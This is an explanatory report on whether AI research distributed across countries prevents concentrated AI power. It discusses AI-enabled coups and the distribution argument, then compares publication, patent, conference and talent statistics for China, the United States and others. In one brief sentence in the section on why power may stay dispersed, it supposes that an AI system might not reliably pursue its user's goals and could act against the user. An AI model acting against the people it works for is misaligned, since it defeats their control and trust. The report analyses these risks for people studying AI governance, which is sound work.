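# AI Research Leadership Across Countries and the Risk of Concentrated AI Power

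## What is concentrated AI power, and why might distributed research prevent it?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds systems able to do work that otherwise takes human thought, such as writing, programming, translation and scientific research. AI power is concentrated when control over the most advanced of these systems gives one country, a few companies or a small group of people more influence than everyone else together can check. A common reply to this worry is that no country or company could keep the technology to itself, because AI research goes on in many countries, most of all China and the United States, and Chinese companies in particular give away many of their models.

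How much concentration counts as dangerous depends on the definition. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's analysis for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines it as a small number of people making all the important decisions about the future. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, uses a broader definition, in which power and resources gather in the hands of those who own or can use powerful AI, and inequality grows as a result. A company that becomes very rich through AI meets the survey's definition but falls far short of Hadshar's. A more useful test, between these two, is whether other people can still refuse, outvote, outbid or replace whoever holds the advantage.

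### Countries, companies and small groups

Power can concentrate at three levels. Among countries, one state could gain lasting superiority over the rest, either militarily, through better weapons, intelligence and cyberattacks, or economically. Hadshar describes an extreme economic case she calls "outgrowing the world", in which a country or company with a monopoly on advanced AI grows faster than everyone else for so long that it ends up with nearly all resources. She thinks this is possible but quite speculative.

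At the level of companies, a few firms gain power over a market and then, perhaps, over a state. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a feedback loop in the market, in which more data produces better models, better models attract more users, and more users generate more data. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the AI supply chain, draws on Zingales's 2017 argument that a dominant firm has both the money and the motive to buy political influence, so market power and political power reinforce each other. Hadshar adds that companies could also gain political influence through taxes. Governments now have a selfish reason to keep their citizens healthy and content, because productive workers pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the tax instead, governments would have that reason to please the companies.

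At the last level, power becomes concentrated within a company or a government. A president's circle, the executives of one AI developer or a few officials gain control of the institution and escape oversight. The extreme form is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power, relying on AI instead of many people's cooperation. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this a "self-coup" when the group already holds office.

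Less concentration of AI power between countries can lead to more within one of them. Hadshar illustrates this with an invented scenario in which an American company, Apex AI, automates AI research in 2029, and competitors, some of them Chinese, follow within months. Because it fears that China will overtake it, the US government puts all American AI development under one classified council, on which Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2035 a few executives could dictate terms to the council and to other countries.

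### Why AI might differ from earlier technologies

New technologies have shifted power before. Hadshar gives the examples of the printing press, which helped shift it from the church to city merchants, and factory machines, which shifted it from landowners to capitalists. Each replaced a fairly narrow kind of work, but advanced AI might replace many kinds at once. That could remove an informal check on power, the need for large numbers of people to carry out large undertakings. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to run. People in such numbers can resign, strike, leak documents or refuse orders, so their leaders have to persuade them that the work is at least tolerable.

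Rulers depend on cooperation in the same way. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from the American company that makes the Claude models, argues that authoritarian governments have always needed human enforcers to watch and punish people, and that powerful AI may remove that need. The argument only requires AI that is good enough at this work, obedient, and available in enough copies, not AI that surpasses people at everything.

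AI might also speed up its own development. If AI systems take over much of the research that improves AI, the first developer to reach that point may pull away from the others. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that when growth is faster than exponential, a small initial lead becomes proportionally larger over time, even if everyone is on the same growth path.

Suppose a follower reaches each level of capability six months after the leader, a delay called the lag. If capability grows exponentially, at a constant percentage rate, the leader stays ahead by a constant factor. If capability is instead proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the present date in years and T is the date at which the curve would reach infinity, the leader is ahead by a factor of 1 + 0.5/(T − t). That factor is 1.1 when T is five years away, 2 when it is six months away, and 7 when it is one month away.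 No real process follows such a curve to its end, but a six-month lag could be harmless at one stage and decisive at another.

Hadshar gives several reasons why power may stay dispersed. The self-improvement loop may turn out weak, which would let those who are behind catch up. Commercial competition may make good models available to everyone. Voters, courts and the media hold power now and will fight to keep it if they can tell what is going on. And people who want to seize power may not trust their own AI systems, since a system that does not reliably pursue its user's goals could act against the user.

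### How developers make a frontier model, and what can spread

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developers start with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. During pre-training, the network repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text across a very large body of writing, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each batch of text to reduce the errors. The developers then train the network further on worked examples, human judgements of its answers, and problems whose answers a computer can check, such as those in mathematics and programming. This later training turns the text predictor into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out long tasks.

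All of this requires compute, the computing capacity (mostly specialised chips) used to train and run AI models. Developers rely on scaling laws, the pattern that a model's performance improves predictably as they add computing power and data. They also need chips to serve their customers and, as Anthropic stresses, to run the experiments through which researchers discover better methods. A chip shortage therefore slows research as well as the training of any one model.

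A finished AI model is a file of weights. The maker of a closed model keeps the file on its own servers or a partner's and sells access over the internet. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its maker usually doesn't release the training data or training code. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* distinguishes these models from fully open-source AI, which includes the data and code. People who download the weights can run them privately, modify them and train them further without asking the maker's permission, but they still need chips to run the model and cannot easily rebuild it from scratch.

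At least five things can therefore spread or concentrate separately:

- **Researchers** live in one country and mostly work for one employer at a time, so a country gains them by training them or by attracting them from elsewhere.
- **Published knowledge** serves any number of readers at once. A company can stop publishing, but it cannot take back what it has already published.
- **Compute** is physical. A chip at work in one data centre is not available to another, and a government can block its export. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the US Senate on Anthropic's behalf, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor in China's chances of closing the gap.
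- **Models** copy as easily as any other file once somebody releases or steals the weights.
- **The right to use a model** is separate again, because the owner of a closed model picks its customers. Since September 2025, Chhabra told the senators, Anthropic has refused access from restricted regions such as China, and also to companies anywhere in the world that owners based in those regions control by majority.

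Data and money also contribute to AI power. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) write that AI development requires computing resources, diverse datasets and technical expertise, all of which are concentrated in the West, with China as a notable exception. A country may have some of these assets but lack others. For example, it may have excellent researchers but too few chips, or many downloaded models that it could never have trained.

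### The distribution argument

The reply to the worry about concentrated power has no settled name, and "distribution argument" is a fair label for it. In its strong form it is the claim that AI development spread over many countries and open to all prevents concentrated AI power. Laid out in full, it has five steps:

1. Several countries have substantial capacity for AI research.
2. Research capacity yields frontier models.
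3. Openness, through published papers and open-weight releases, carries new capability to others quickly.
4. Rivals with similar models restrain each other, and restrain their own leaders.
5. The spread of capability does not create dangers worse than the one it removes.

A country can get a strong AI model by developing one itself or by downloading one that others have released. A country that lacks the chips or money to train a frontier model may therefore still have a strong one, so such shortages do not necessarily defeat the argument that distributed research could prevent concentrated AI power. But a country that relies on downloads depends on someone with a strong model continuing to give it away. Other countries must also catch up before the leader can make its advantage permanent, and a lag of the same number of months may be short enough in one case and too long in another.

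People often stop at the weaker conclusion that nobody can monopolise advanced AI. The claims about research, models and openness would be enough to support it, but it could be true even if power were concentrated inside each country. For example, two states could have equally good models, each controlled by a handful of people.

The argument needs the claim about restraint to get from "no monopoly" to "no concentrated power". That claim covers relations between states and, separately, relations between leaders and their own people. Between states, restraint resembles a balance of power. A country that can defend its own networks, and whose firms can build or buy AI elsewhere, has less reason to yield to threats. Between leaders and their own people, the mechanism is less clear. Presumably, either citizens, courts, journalists and competing firms with strong models of their own could detect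 and resist abuses, or a leader who abused power would lose researchers and customers to other countries.

Distributed research also has risks. If anyone can run a model, terrorists can too, and developers in a close race may skimp on safety. The last step of the argument is that these risks are smaller than the danger of concentrated power, though nobody can measure either well.

### Who makes the argument, and who rejects it

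Few people defend all five steps together. Chinese leaders make a diplomatic version of the argument, concerned mostly with relations between states. In *Forging Ahead with Resolve Toward a Bright Future for the Asia-Pacific*, a speech to business leaders in Shenzhen in November, Xi (2026) called for an "equality-based and orderly multipolar world" and for open doors in place of closed ones. He also called for deeper cooperation on AI, according to Gulf News' *Chinese President calls for stronger AI cooperation at APEC CEO Summit 2026* (2026). In *Riding the wave of innovation*, written for the state news agency Xinhua, Xiong (2026) presented the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, whose creation Xi had announced in July, as a public good.

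Advocates of open models focus more on concentration among companies. Microsoft says more than 270 companies and organisations have signed its open letter of 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers, cloud providers, chipmakers and application builders, and that a few closed models would each be a single point of failure. They concede that developers cannot control a model once it is released. According to The Indian Express, more than 200 start-ups had warned the US government two days earlier that restricting access to foreign models could create a monopoly among the largest AI companies.

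The letter offers awkward support for the full distribution argument, since it calls for openness as a means to American leadership. Its signatories also have money at stake. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* notes that Microsoft and Google sell access to open models, and that many backers want to curb the market power of Anthropic and OpenAI.

Okolo and Raji want AI capacity and a say in its governance to spread to what they call the Global Majority, countries in Africa, Asia, the Caribbean, Latin America and Oceania that have experienced socioeconomic marginalisation. They worry mainly about dependence on foreign technology and rules, and hardly discuss coups. Hadshar accepts part of this case for different reasons. She would share the best capabilities widely where that is safe, and otherwise only with several trusted parties such as Congress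 and auditors. She also grants that concentration could lower some risks, because a sole developer would have no one to race and a weapon held by one party is easier to guard.

Anthropic rejects the argument most directly. *2028* proposes that the United States and its allies lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. It argues that the political system in which the strongest AI arises will shape the rules for its use, and that a neck-and-neck race would weaken safety work on both sides. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, extended the case to open weights in a July 2026 statement. His main fear is an authoritarian government with superior AI, and he considers openness irrelevant to that threat because the most dangerous model may be one that developers train in secret and give only to the army and security services. He would withhold chips from China and stop industrial-scale distillation,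 the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Anthropic has interests here as well. The Decoder, citing the *New York Times*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models, whose low prices put both under pressure. Amodei denied in his statement that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban. In an essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he also placed AI companies in the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because they control the data centres, models and expertise, and some have daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users.

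## Which countries produce the most, and the most influential, AI research?

The distribution argument starts from the claim that several countries have substantial capacity for AI research. Analysts usually support this claim by counting papers, patents and citations, and crediting each to the country where its authors work. China produces the most papers and patents by most counts, while the United States still leads in the small set of most-cited papers. The published shares vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how analysts count.

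### Publications and citations

Many of the figures in circulation come from the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. The report uses an automatic classifier to identify AI publications among the English-language computer science publications in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work. It counted about 258,000 for 2024, up from 102,000 for 2013. China had 17.8% of them, Europe 11.1%, India 7.6% and the United States 7.3%.

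In the same source, the order by citations is slightly different. Chinese work received 20.6% of all citations to AI publications, European work 19.5% and American work 12.6%. Based on each country's citation share divided by its publication share, American papers averaged about one and a half times as many citations as Chinese papers, and European papers averaged about as many as American ones.

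"Chinese" here refers to the institution, so a paper that a Chinese citizen writes at Stanford counts toward the American total. The shares therefore don't measure where researchers grew up or studied.

### Why China's share ranges from 18% to 36%

Anyone who looks up China's share of AI publications will also find 23.2% and nearly 36%. Each figure has a traceable origin.

China's 17.8% share is so low mainly because 39.3% of the 2024 publications have no known country. OpenAlex takes an author's country from the institution on the paper or, failing that, infers it from the author's recent work, but often it can do neither. Stanford HAI keeps these papers in the total, which lowers every country's share. A year earlier, only 20.7% of publications lacked a country and China's share was 23.2%, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). Among publications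 whose country is known, China's share was 29.2% in both years, despite the apparent fall of more than five points, and the American share rose slightly, from 11.6% to 12.0%. Excluding the unlabelled papers assumes that they are split among countries in the same proportions as the rest, which may be wrong.

The 23.2% figure still circulates because journalists have carried it over. The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports on the new edition but gives China 23.2% of publications and 69.7% of patents, both 2023 figures from the old one. The same passage gives the new citation shares, 20.6% and 12.6%, and so presents figures from two different years as if they were from the same year.

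*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) gives the highest figure. It also uses OpenAlex, but through data that the OECD had already processed. Unlike Stanford HAI's data, the OECD's data leave out papers without an affiliation (almost half of the total), include only papers that OpenAlex files under "AI" or "machine learning" (a narrower definition), and split the credit for joint papers.

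If a paper has two authors in the United States and one in China, Stanford HAI gives each country one full credit, a method called whole counting. Under fractional counting, which Hung prefers, the United States gets two thirds of a credit and China one third. Whole counting favors countries that take part in many international papers, even when their share of the authors is small.

| China's share of AI publications | Year | Source | Papers with no known country | Credit for joint papers |
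|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.2% | 2023 | Stanford HAI, 2025 edition | In the total | Full credit to each country |
| 17.8% | 2024 | Stanford HAI, 2026 edition | In the total | Full credit to each country |
| 29.2% | 2024 | Calculated from the 2026 edition | Left out | Full credit to each country |
| 33.1% | 2024 | Hung | Left out | Split among authors |
| 35.9% | 2025, provisional | Hung | Left out | Split among authors |

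The missing countries therefore account for most of the gap between 18% and 36%. The difference between 29.2% and 33.1% reflects the counting method, the definition of AI and the date each team took its data, and the published figures are not enough to separate these effects. The last increase comes from one more year of Chinese growth, though OpenAlex had not finished indexing that year.

China probably produced about 30% of AI publications in 2024, compared with about 12% for the United States. China's figure may be low because Stanford HAI counts only publications in English.

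Hung's longer series gives some reason for caution about trends. China's share rose from 4.9% in 2000 to 28.7% in 2010, fell to 17.0% in 2015, and then rose to 35.9% in 2025. The American share fell from 27.6% to 12.0% between 2000 and 2025. Shares add up to 100%, so a country can lose share while its researchers publish more every year.

### The most-cited papers

A count of all papers gives a minor conference paper the same weight as one that changes the field, so Stanford HAI also lists the 100 most-cited AI publications of each year. American institutions appeared on 64 of them in 2021, 58 in 2022, 50 in 2023 and 46 in 2024. Chinese institutions appeared on 33 in 2021, 34 in both 2022 and 2023, and 41 in 2024. Each country on a joint paper gets full credit, so the totals for all countries add up to more than 100.

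If both trends continue, China will overtake the United States on this measure within a few years. But the list is short and unstable. Australia had 2 papers on it in 2023 and 14 in 2024, a larger jump than any improvement in its research could explain. Stanford HAI also warns that the list can change as recent papers gather citations.

China already leads on a broader measure. Hung calls a paper high-impact if its citations per year put it in the top quarter of AI papers, and he finds that China has recently had the largest share of these. He points out that this is partly because China publishes more papers. He also treats citations as evidence of influence, not quality, because they depend on the size of a field, the language of a paper and the habit of citing work that is already famous. China's lead on this measure is compatible with the United States' narrowing lead among the top hundred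 papers.

### Patents

The gap between volume and influence looks widest in patents. China accounted for 74.2% of the roughly 131,000 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, and the United States for 12.1%, down from a peak of 42.8% in 2015. Yet American patents received 51.9% of all forward citations (references from later patents), compared with 29.8% for Chinese patents.

These two sets of numbers cover different periods, which the usual comparison doesn't account for. The grant shares are for 2024 alone, whereas the citations are to all patents granted between 2010 and 2024. The American share of grants was much higher in the middle of that period, and older patents have had longer to collect citations, so some of the apparent American advantage is due to the age of the patents.

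Age does not explain all of the difference in citations. Stanford HAI also tracked how long patents take to receive a first citation, and found that 19% of American patents remained uncited, against 44% of Chinese ones. But patents mostly cite others from the same country, and citation customs differ between patent offices. American filings cite Chinese patents much more often than Chinese filings cite American ones. Patent law also varies, so patents may be easier to obtain in some countries than in others. Patent counts are good evidence that Chinese institutions do a great deal of applied AI work, but weak evidence about who makes the important inventions.

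### Papers at the leading conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at conferences, two of the most prestigious being NeurIPS and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Reviewers reject most submissions. NeurIPS (2025) reported accepting 5,290 of 21,575. Accepted papers also name their authors' institutions, which largely solves the problem of papers whose country is unknown.

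*From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz and colleagues, 2025) analyses every paper that NeurIPS accepted in 2025 for AI World, a website that maps AI research. Chinese and American institutions wrote a large share of these papers, and the analysis describes Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as hubs that increasingly shape the field. Researchers from Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led the three best papers.

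Dmytro Lopushanskyy, a computer scientist in Seattle, analyzed papers from ICLR 2026. South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* reports that he found that mainland China accounted for about 44% of the papers among the top 50 institutions, the United States 32%, Hong Kong 7.7% and Europe less than 10%. Chinese universities took the top four places, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had 332 papers, about twice as many as Stanford.

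Lopushanskyy's chart gave every institution full credit for each paper it appeared on, so a paper by four Chinese universities earned China four credits, while a paper by one American university earned the United States one. When he split each paper's credit among its institutions, mainland China's share fell to 28.1%, compared with 28.3% for the United States. The drop suggests that Chinese papers tend to list more institutions. Ranking only the top 50 institutions also favours a country whose research is concentrated in a few very large universities. Hung splits credit too and still finds a big Chinese lead, but his data cover everything from major conferences to minor journals. At ICLR, where reviewers select more strictly, the two countries are about level.

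The United States leads among the papers that ICLR's organisers select for talks, known as orals. They select about 4% of papers, and most of the others get a poster. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) reports that Chinese institutions make up about 40% of the affiliations on posters and 30% on orals, while American institutions make up about 30% on posters and 40% on orals. SuanNi's post *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026* counts 5,000 credits for Chinese institutions, 3,785 for American ones, 1,594 for European ones and 2,192 for the rest of the world. Only 158 of the Chinese credits, or about 3%, were for orals.

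Chinese universities produce high-quality research as well as a large number of papers. Tsinghua had 19 orals among 331 papers in SuanNi's count, a rate of nearly 6%, well above the conference average. China's lower overall rate comes from institutions further down the list.

### India, Singapore, Europe and the rest

India and the United States publish similar amounts of AI research. India produced 7.6% of publications in 2024 and the United States 7.3%, by Stanford HAI's count, while Hung's count for 2025 gives India 9.8% and the United States 12.0%. India has many AI researchers but few leading institutions, and its research is much less influential. In 2023 it had 9.2% of publications but 6.1% of citations, and in 2024 it had 4 of the 100 most-cited papers and 0.4% of patent grants.

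Singapore wrote less than 1% of the world's AI papers in 2025 by Hung's count, but had 6 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, more than India or Canada. Praas and colleagues single out its two main universities for their presence at NeurIPS, along with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and a university in Abu Dhabi that opened in 2019. South Korea received the most AI patents per person in 2024, with 14.3 for every 100,000 people, compared with 7.0 in China and 4.7 in the United States.

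The 27 members of the European Union together had 12.4% of publications in 2025, slightly more than the United States but down from 29.5% in 2000. Germany alone accounts for 2.8%, France for 1.7% and Spain for 1.0%, while Britain, outside the EU, accounts for 2.7%. At ICLR, the strongest European institutions were in Britain and Switzerland, which are both outside the EU. Among the top 100 institutions, AI World found Singapore and South Korea competitive with the whole EU. Hung cites a European Commission report by Balland and colleagues, who found that Europe's research centres have much weaker links with each other than American ones do. They attribute this to separate national rules and funding.

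Country totals also don't show what researchers work on. Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. They counted a country as specialising in a topic if the topic made up a larger share of its papers than of papers worldwide. The United States specialised in a wide range of topics, especially language processing and robotics. China specialised mainly in computer vision (the analysis of images) and older statistical methods. Japan concentrated on robotics, Germany on language and France on mathematical topics.

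They also found that countries mostly take up new topics close to the ones they already know, judged by whether the same authors tend to write about both. That would make a country slow to acquire a new strength. But their data end in 2021, before the surge of work on large language models, and the field has shifted since. Praas, Balland and colleagues (2025) found in *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* that by 2025 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from trial and error, and robotics together formed the largest field at NeurIPS.

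Stanford HAI describes AI research as becoming more geographically distributed, but Hung found that concentration, measured as the sum of the squared shares of output, has risen since 2013. One divided by that sum gives the effective number of players, which is the number of equal-sized players that would produce the same concentration. Counting the EU as one unit alongside eight other countries, his figures imply an effective number of about 4.1 in 2000, 5.1 in 2020 and 3.9 in 2025. Output spread out as the United States and Europe lost share, then concentrated again as China's share grew. Several countries have substantial research capacity, as the distribution argument requires, but since 2020 the trend has been towards concentration in China.

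### What companies no longer publish

All of these measures miss unpublished work. Companies alone wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022, 7 in 2023 and 6 in 2024. Papers they wrote jointly with universities also fell, from 35 in 2022 to 25 in 2023, according to the 2025 edition of the Index. Stanford HAI attributes the decline to competition leading many company laboratories to publish less often or disclose less when they do. Meanwhile, companies made over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025, and universities on their own made one.

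Companies still produce some of the most-cited AI research. Google appears on seven of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024, as many as Stanford, and Microsoft on five. Only six papers on the list come from companies alone, so much of the other company work on it must be joint. Some of the best-known company papers are technical reports that accompany a product, such as those for OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 2, both among the most-cited of 2023. Such a report can attract thousands of citations even if no one can rebuild the model from it. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

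Unpublished company research probably distorts the comparison between countries too. Industry wrote about a quarter of American AI publications in 2024 and 18% of Chinese ones, so the record loses more American research when companies stop publishing. Hung suggests that some American research has moved from universities to company laboratories whose results are less likely to appear in OpenAlex. He cites Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that deep-learning specialists and the most cited researchers are the most likely to leave for industry. The falling American share may therefore reflect less publishing as well as less research, and paper counts cannot show how much each contributes.

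Paper counts are still decent evidence that a country can train researchers and understand new results quickly, but poor evidence that it can build a frontier model, because companies increasingly keep the methods behind those models to themselves. The distribution argument also depends partly on published research spreading new capabilities to other countries, which happens less as companies publish less.

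## Where do leading AI researchers come from, and where do they work?

Paper counts attribute research to the countries of the authors' institutions, regardless of where the authors grew up or studied. Counting researchers gives a better idea of which countries have the people to build advanced AI and which could lose them. The largest recent count, the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, September 2026), traced 10,280 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2025, about 40% of the conference's authors, from first degree to current employer. Of these, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. In 2022, the United States led by 46% to 27%.

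Ma and Yang define a researcher's country of origin as the country where they earned their first degree. By that definition, 57% of the researchers came from China, up from 46% in 2022, and 13% came from the United States, down from 20%. The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in China also rose, from 57% to 69%.

### Who is in the sample

The study continues a series that the think tank MacroPolo ran until it closed in 2025. MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* aimed to determine where top researchers come from, where they work now and what career path they took. The country of a researcher's first degree is only a rough measure of nationality, since a Chinese citizen who went to college in Ohio counts as American.

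The career histories come from profiles that researchers fill in themselves on OpenReview, the website that handles NeurIPS submissions. Ma and Yang processed the profiles with AI coding tools, and people checked the results, according to Stan (2026) in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*. The sample excludes authors without a detailed profile. According to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race*, this leaves too many university researchers and too few from companies. Ma and Yang think this distorts the trend for Europe but not for the United States or China.

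China's lead is about 660 people, which is narrow enough for such a bias to matter. If the United States were ahead by a little over four percentage points among the roughly 15,400 authors the study leaves out, the lead would disappear. Company researchers are probably more common in that group, and many of them work for American firms. Google's ranking may reflect this bias. It ranked first among institutions in the 2022 edition, but in 2025 Peking University, Tsinghua and the South Korean institute KAIST took the top three places. Yet in AI World's data on all accepted papers, Google came second, behind Tsinghua, according to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The comparison is suggestive at best, because one ranking counts people and the other counts affiliations on papers.

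The safer conclusion is that the two countries are roughly level and that China has gained a great deal of ground. The gap between them shifted by 26 points in three years. Some of that may come from a change of method, because the previous edition drew a much smaller random sample, but a shift that large is hard to explain by sampling alone. The 2022 starting point is also slightly uncertain. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang 2025), a separate Carnegie analysis, gives that year's shares as 42% for the United States and 28% for China, which would mean the American share fell by 8 points instead of 12.

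*The Economist* made its own count of more than 4,000 NeurIPS 2025 authors. VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc áp đảo nguồn nhân lực AI toàn cầu*, a Vietnamese report on the count, states that 51% of them started out in China, up from 29% in 2019, and 12% in the United States, down from 20%. Nine of the ten universities that educated the most authors are Chinese. Tsinghua educated about 4%, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the only American university in the ten, educated about 1%. The difference between 51% and 57% gives a fair idea of how much the answer depends on the sample, though China has more than half either way.

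### A home-educated workforce in China and a mixed one in the United States

Of the researchers in the sample, 57% took their first degrees in China, and 69% of those work there. People who both studied and work in China therefore make up about 39% of the sample. Since 41% of the sample works in China, nearly all of the researchers there took their first degrees in the country. Hindustan Times puts the share at 97% of about 4,100 people, which leaves only a hundred or so who took a first degree elsewhere.

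China's share of the researchers rose from 27% in 2022 to 41% in 2025, with greater output of graduates and greater retention contributing about equally. Had retention stayed at its 2022 level, the share would have reached only about 34%. Other countries would find it hard to match China's supply of graduates quickly. According to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese report on an article by Ma in the *Washington Post*, China awarded about 1.7 million first degrees in science and engineering in 2020, against 500,000 in the United States.

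Only 34% of the roughly 3,500 US-based researchers in Carnegie's sample earned their first degrees in the United States. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, estimates that 35.7% of top researchers in the country were of Chinese origin in 2025. If that share holds in Carnegie's sample, about 1,250 of the US-based researchers are of Chinese origin, or 12% of the whole sample. If they all moved to China, China would employ about 53% of the sample and the United States 22%.

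Nikkei Asia cites a study by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, in which 38% of top researchers at American organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. This older figure and the newer one do not form a trend because they come from different studies, though comparing them can make the share look as if it is falling. The Carnegie Endowment compared its own figures for both years and found that the share rose by four points.

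The share of Chinese or Chinese-educated researchers varies between company teams. VnEconomy, citing *The Economist*, reports that half the staff of Meta's new superintelligence laboratory were Chinese, while about 15% of the people behind OpenAI's GPT-5 held a Chinese degree. These figures measure different things, since a Chinese researcher may have only foreign degrees. But they show that Chinese-educated researchers work at leading American companies, which conference samples cover poorly.

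The Carnegie Endowment also reports a net gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States "in 2025" and a net loss of 1,729 for China. Each figure is the number of researchers working in the country minus the number who took a first degree there, which was 1,369 for the United States and 5,903 for China. The figures therefore add up moves over whole careers, some made decades ago, rather than moves during one year. China can have a large net loss even while it keeps more of its new graduates each year.

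### What the ratio of 30 to 1 measures

The study's most widely repeated number is a ratio of 30 to 1 in favour of the United States, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. Some news reports describe it as a measure of migration. For example, IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* says one researcher moves from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in America.

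Ma and Yang define the ratio more narrowly, as the number of Chinese-origin researchers in the United States divided by the number of US-origin researchers in China. A researcher who earned a first degree at Tsinghua and a doctorate in Pittsburgh, then returned to Beijing, is counted in neither number, because both origin and workplace are China. The ratio therefore does not measure whether Chinese researchers are returning.

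The ratio also depends on very few people. If about 1,250 Chinese-origin researchers work in the United States, a ratio of 30 to 1 implies around 40 US-origin researchers in China. The same calculation for 2022 gives about ten. Three more US-origin researchers in China that year would have cut the ratio from 46 to about 36, and three fewer would have raised it to about 66. With numbers this small, the fall to 30 can't support a claim about a trend.

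The size of the imbalance is clearer. Very few people with American first degrees do leading AI research in China, even though China has introduced a visa for scientists and offered generous research grants over the past two years (The Straits Times, *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers*, 2026). So far China has built its workforce by educating people and keeping them, with little help from foreign recruits.

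### How high retention and falling arrivals can both be true

Most Chinese researchers who are already in the United States stay. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 Chinese-origin researchers in MacroPolo's sample of 675 NeurIPS 2019 authors who were then at American institutions, and looked up where they worked in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, ten had left for Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were finishing doctorates or in postdoctoral posts. Sheehan and Zhuang had expected more departures, given years of political tension, but 87% is close to the historical stay rate of about 90% for Chinese researchers who come to the United States for doctorates.

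With only 100 people in the sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 80% to a little over 90%. Six years may also be too short to judge, because Tech Buzz China's *China AI Atlas*, an early-stage dataset that deserves some caution, suggests that researchers who return to China tend to do so seven to ten years after a doctorate. Those who left have also had more influence than their small number implies. Of the ten who went to China, two founded companies, two took senior jobs at technology giants and five became professors at top universities. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and started Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, in 2023.

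None of this shows whether new researchers are still coming to America, because researchers who never left China aren't counted among those who stayed in America. Shares of all Chinese-origin researchers at each conference come closer to showing this. The table's American shares for 2022 and 2025 are estimates calculated from Carnegie's counts and Qian's 35.7%.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
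| Chinese-origin researchers who work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States | 56% | about 32% | about 21% |
| Chinese-origin researchers who work elsewhere | 7% | about 11% | about 10% |
| Share of US-based researchers who are of Chinese origin | 27% | about 32% | about 36% |

The share of Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States has fallen by more than half, yet they make up a growing share of the American workforce. Both can happen because the total number of Chinese-origin researchers has grown quickly. NeurIPS had 9,617 authors in 2022 and 25,677 in 2025, and China's share of them rose. If Carnegie's samples are representative, the number of Chinese-origin authors in the United States increased from about 1,400 to about 3,100. News reports often confuse the two shares. IANS, for example, writes that the share of Chinese-origin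 researchers working in the United States increased, when only their share of the American workforce did.

The shift toward China may continue. VnEconomy reports that the share of young Chinese researchers who stayed in China to study and do research rose from 30% in 2019 to 68% in 2025, and that the rate of return from abroad rose from 12% to 28%. *The Economist* projects that if these trends continue, China could employ twice as many AI researchers as the United States by 2028. In Carnegie's data, the ratio of China-based to US-based researchers doubled from about 0.6 in 2022 to 1.2 in 2025, so another doubling in three years would be enough to reach that level. The projection assumes that neither country changes its policies.

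China's leading AI researchers are also younger than those in Western countries. Digital Science, a research-data company, classifies 47% of the Chinese group as students, compared with 30% of the Western group. Where the Chinese students go after their degrees will matter more over the next decade than where today's professors live.

### The "89% drop" in researchers moving to the United States

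According to a chapter highlight in Stanford's AI Index, arrivals of AI researchers and developers in the United States have fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the latest year. But the chart behind it shows net flow, which is arrivals minus departures. According to Stanford HAI, US net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and was 26.0 in 2025.

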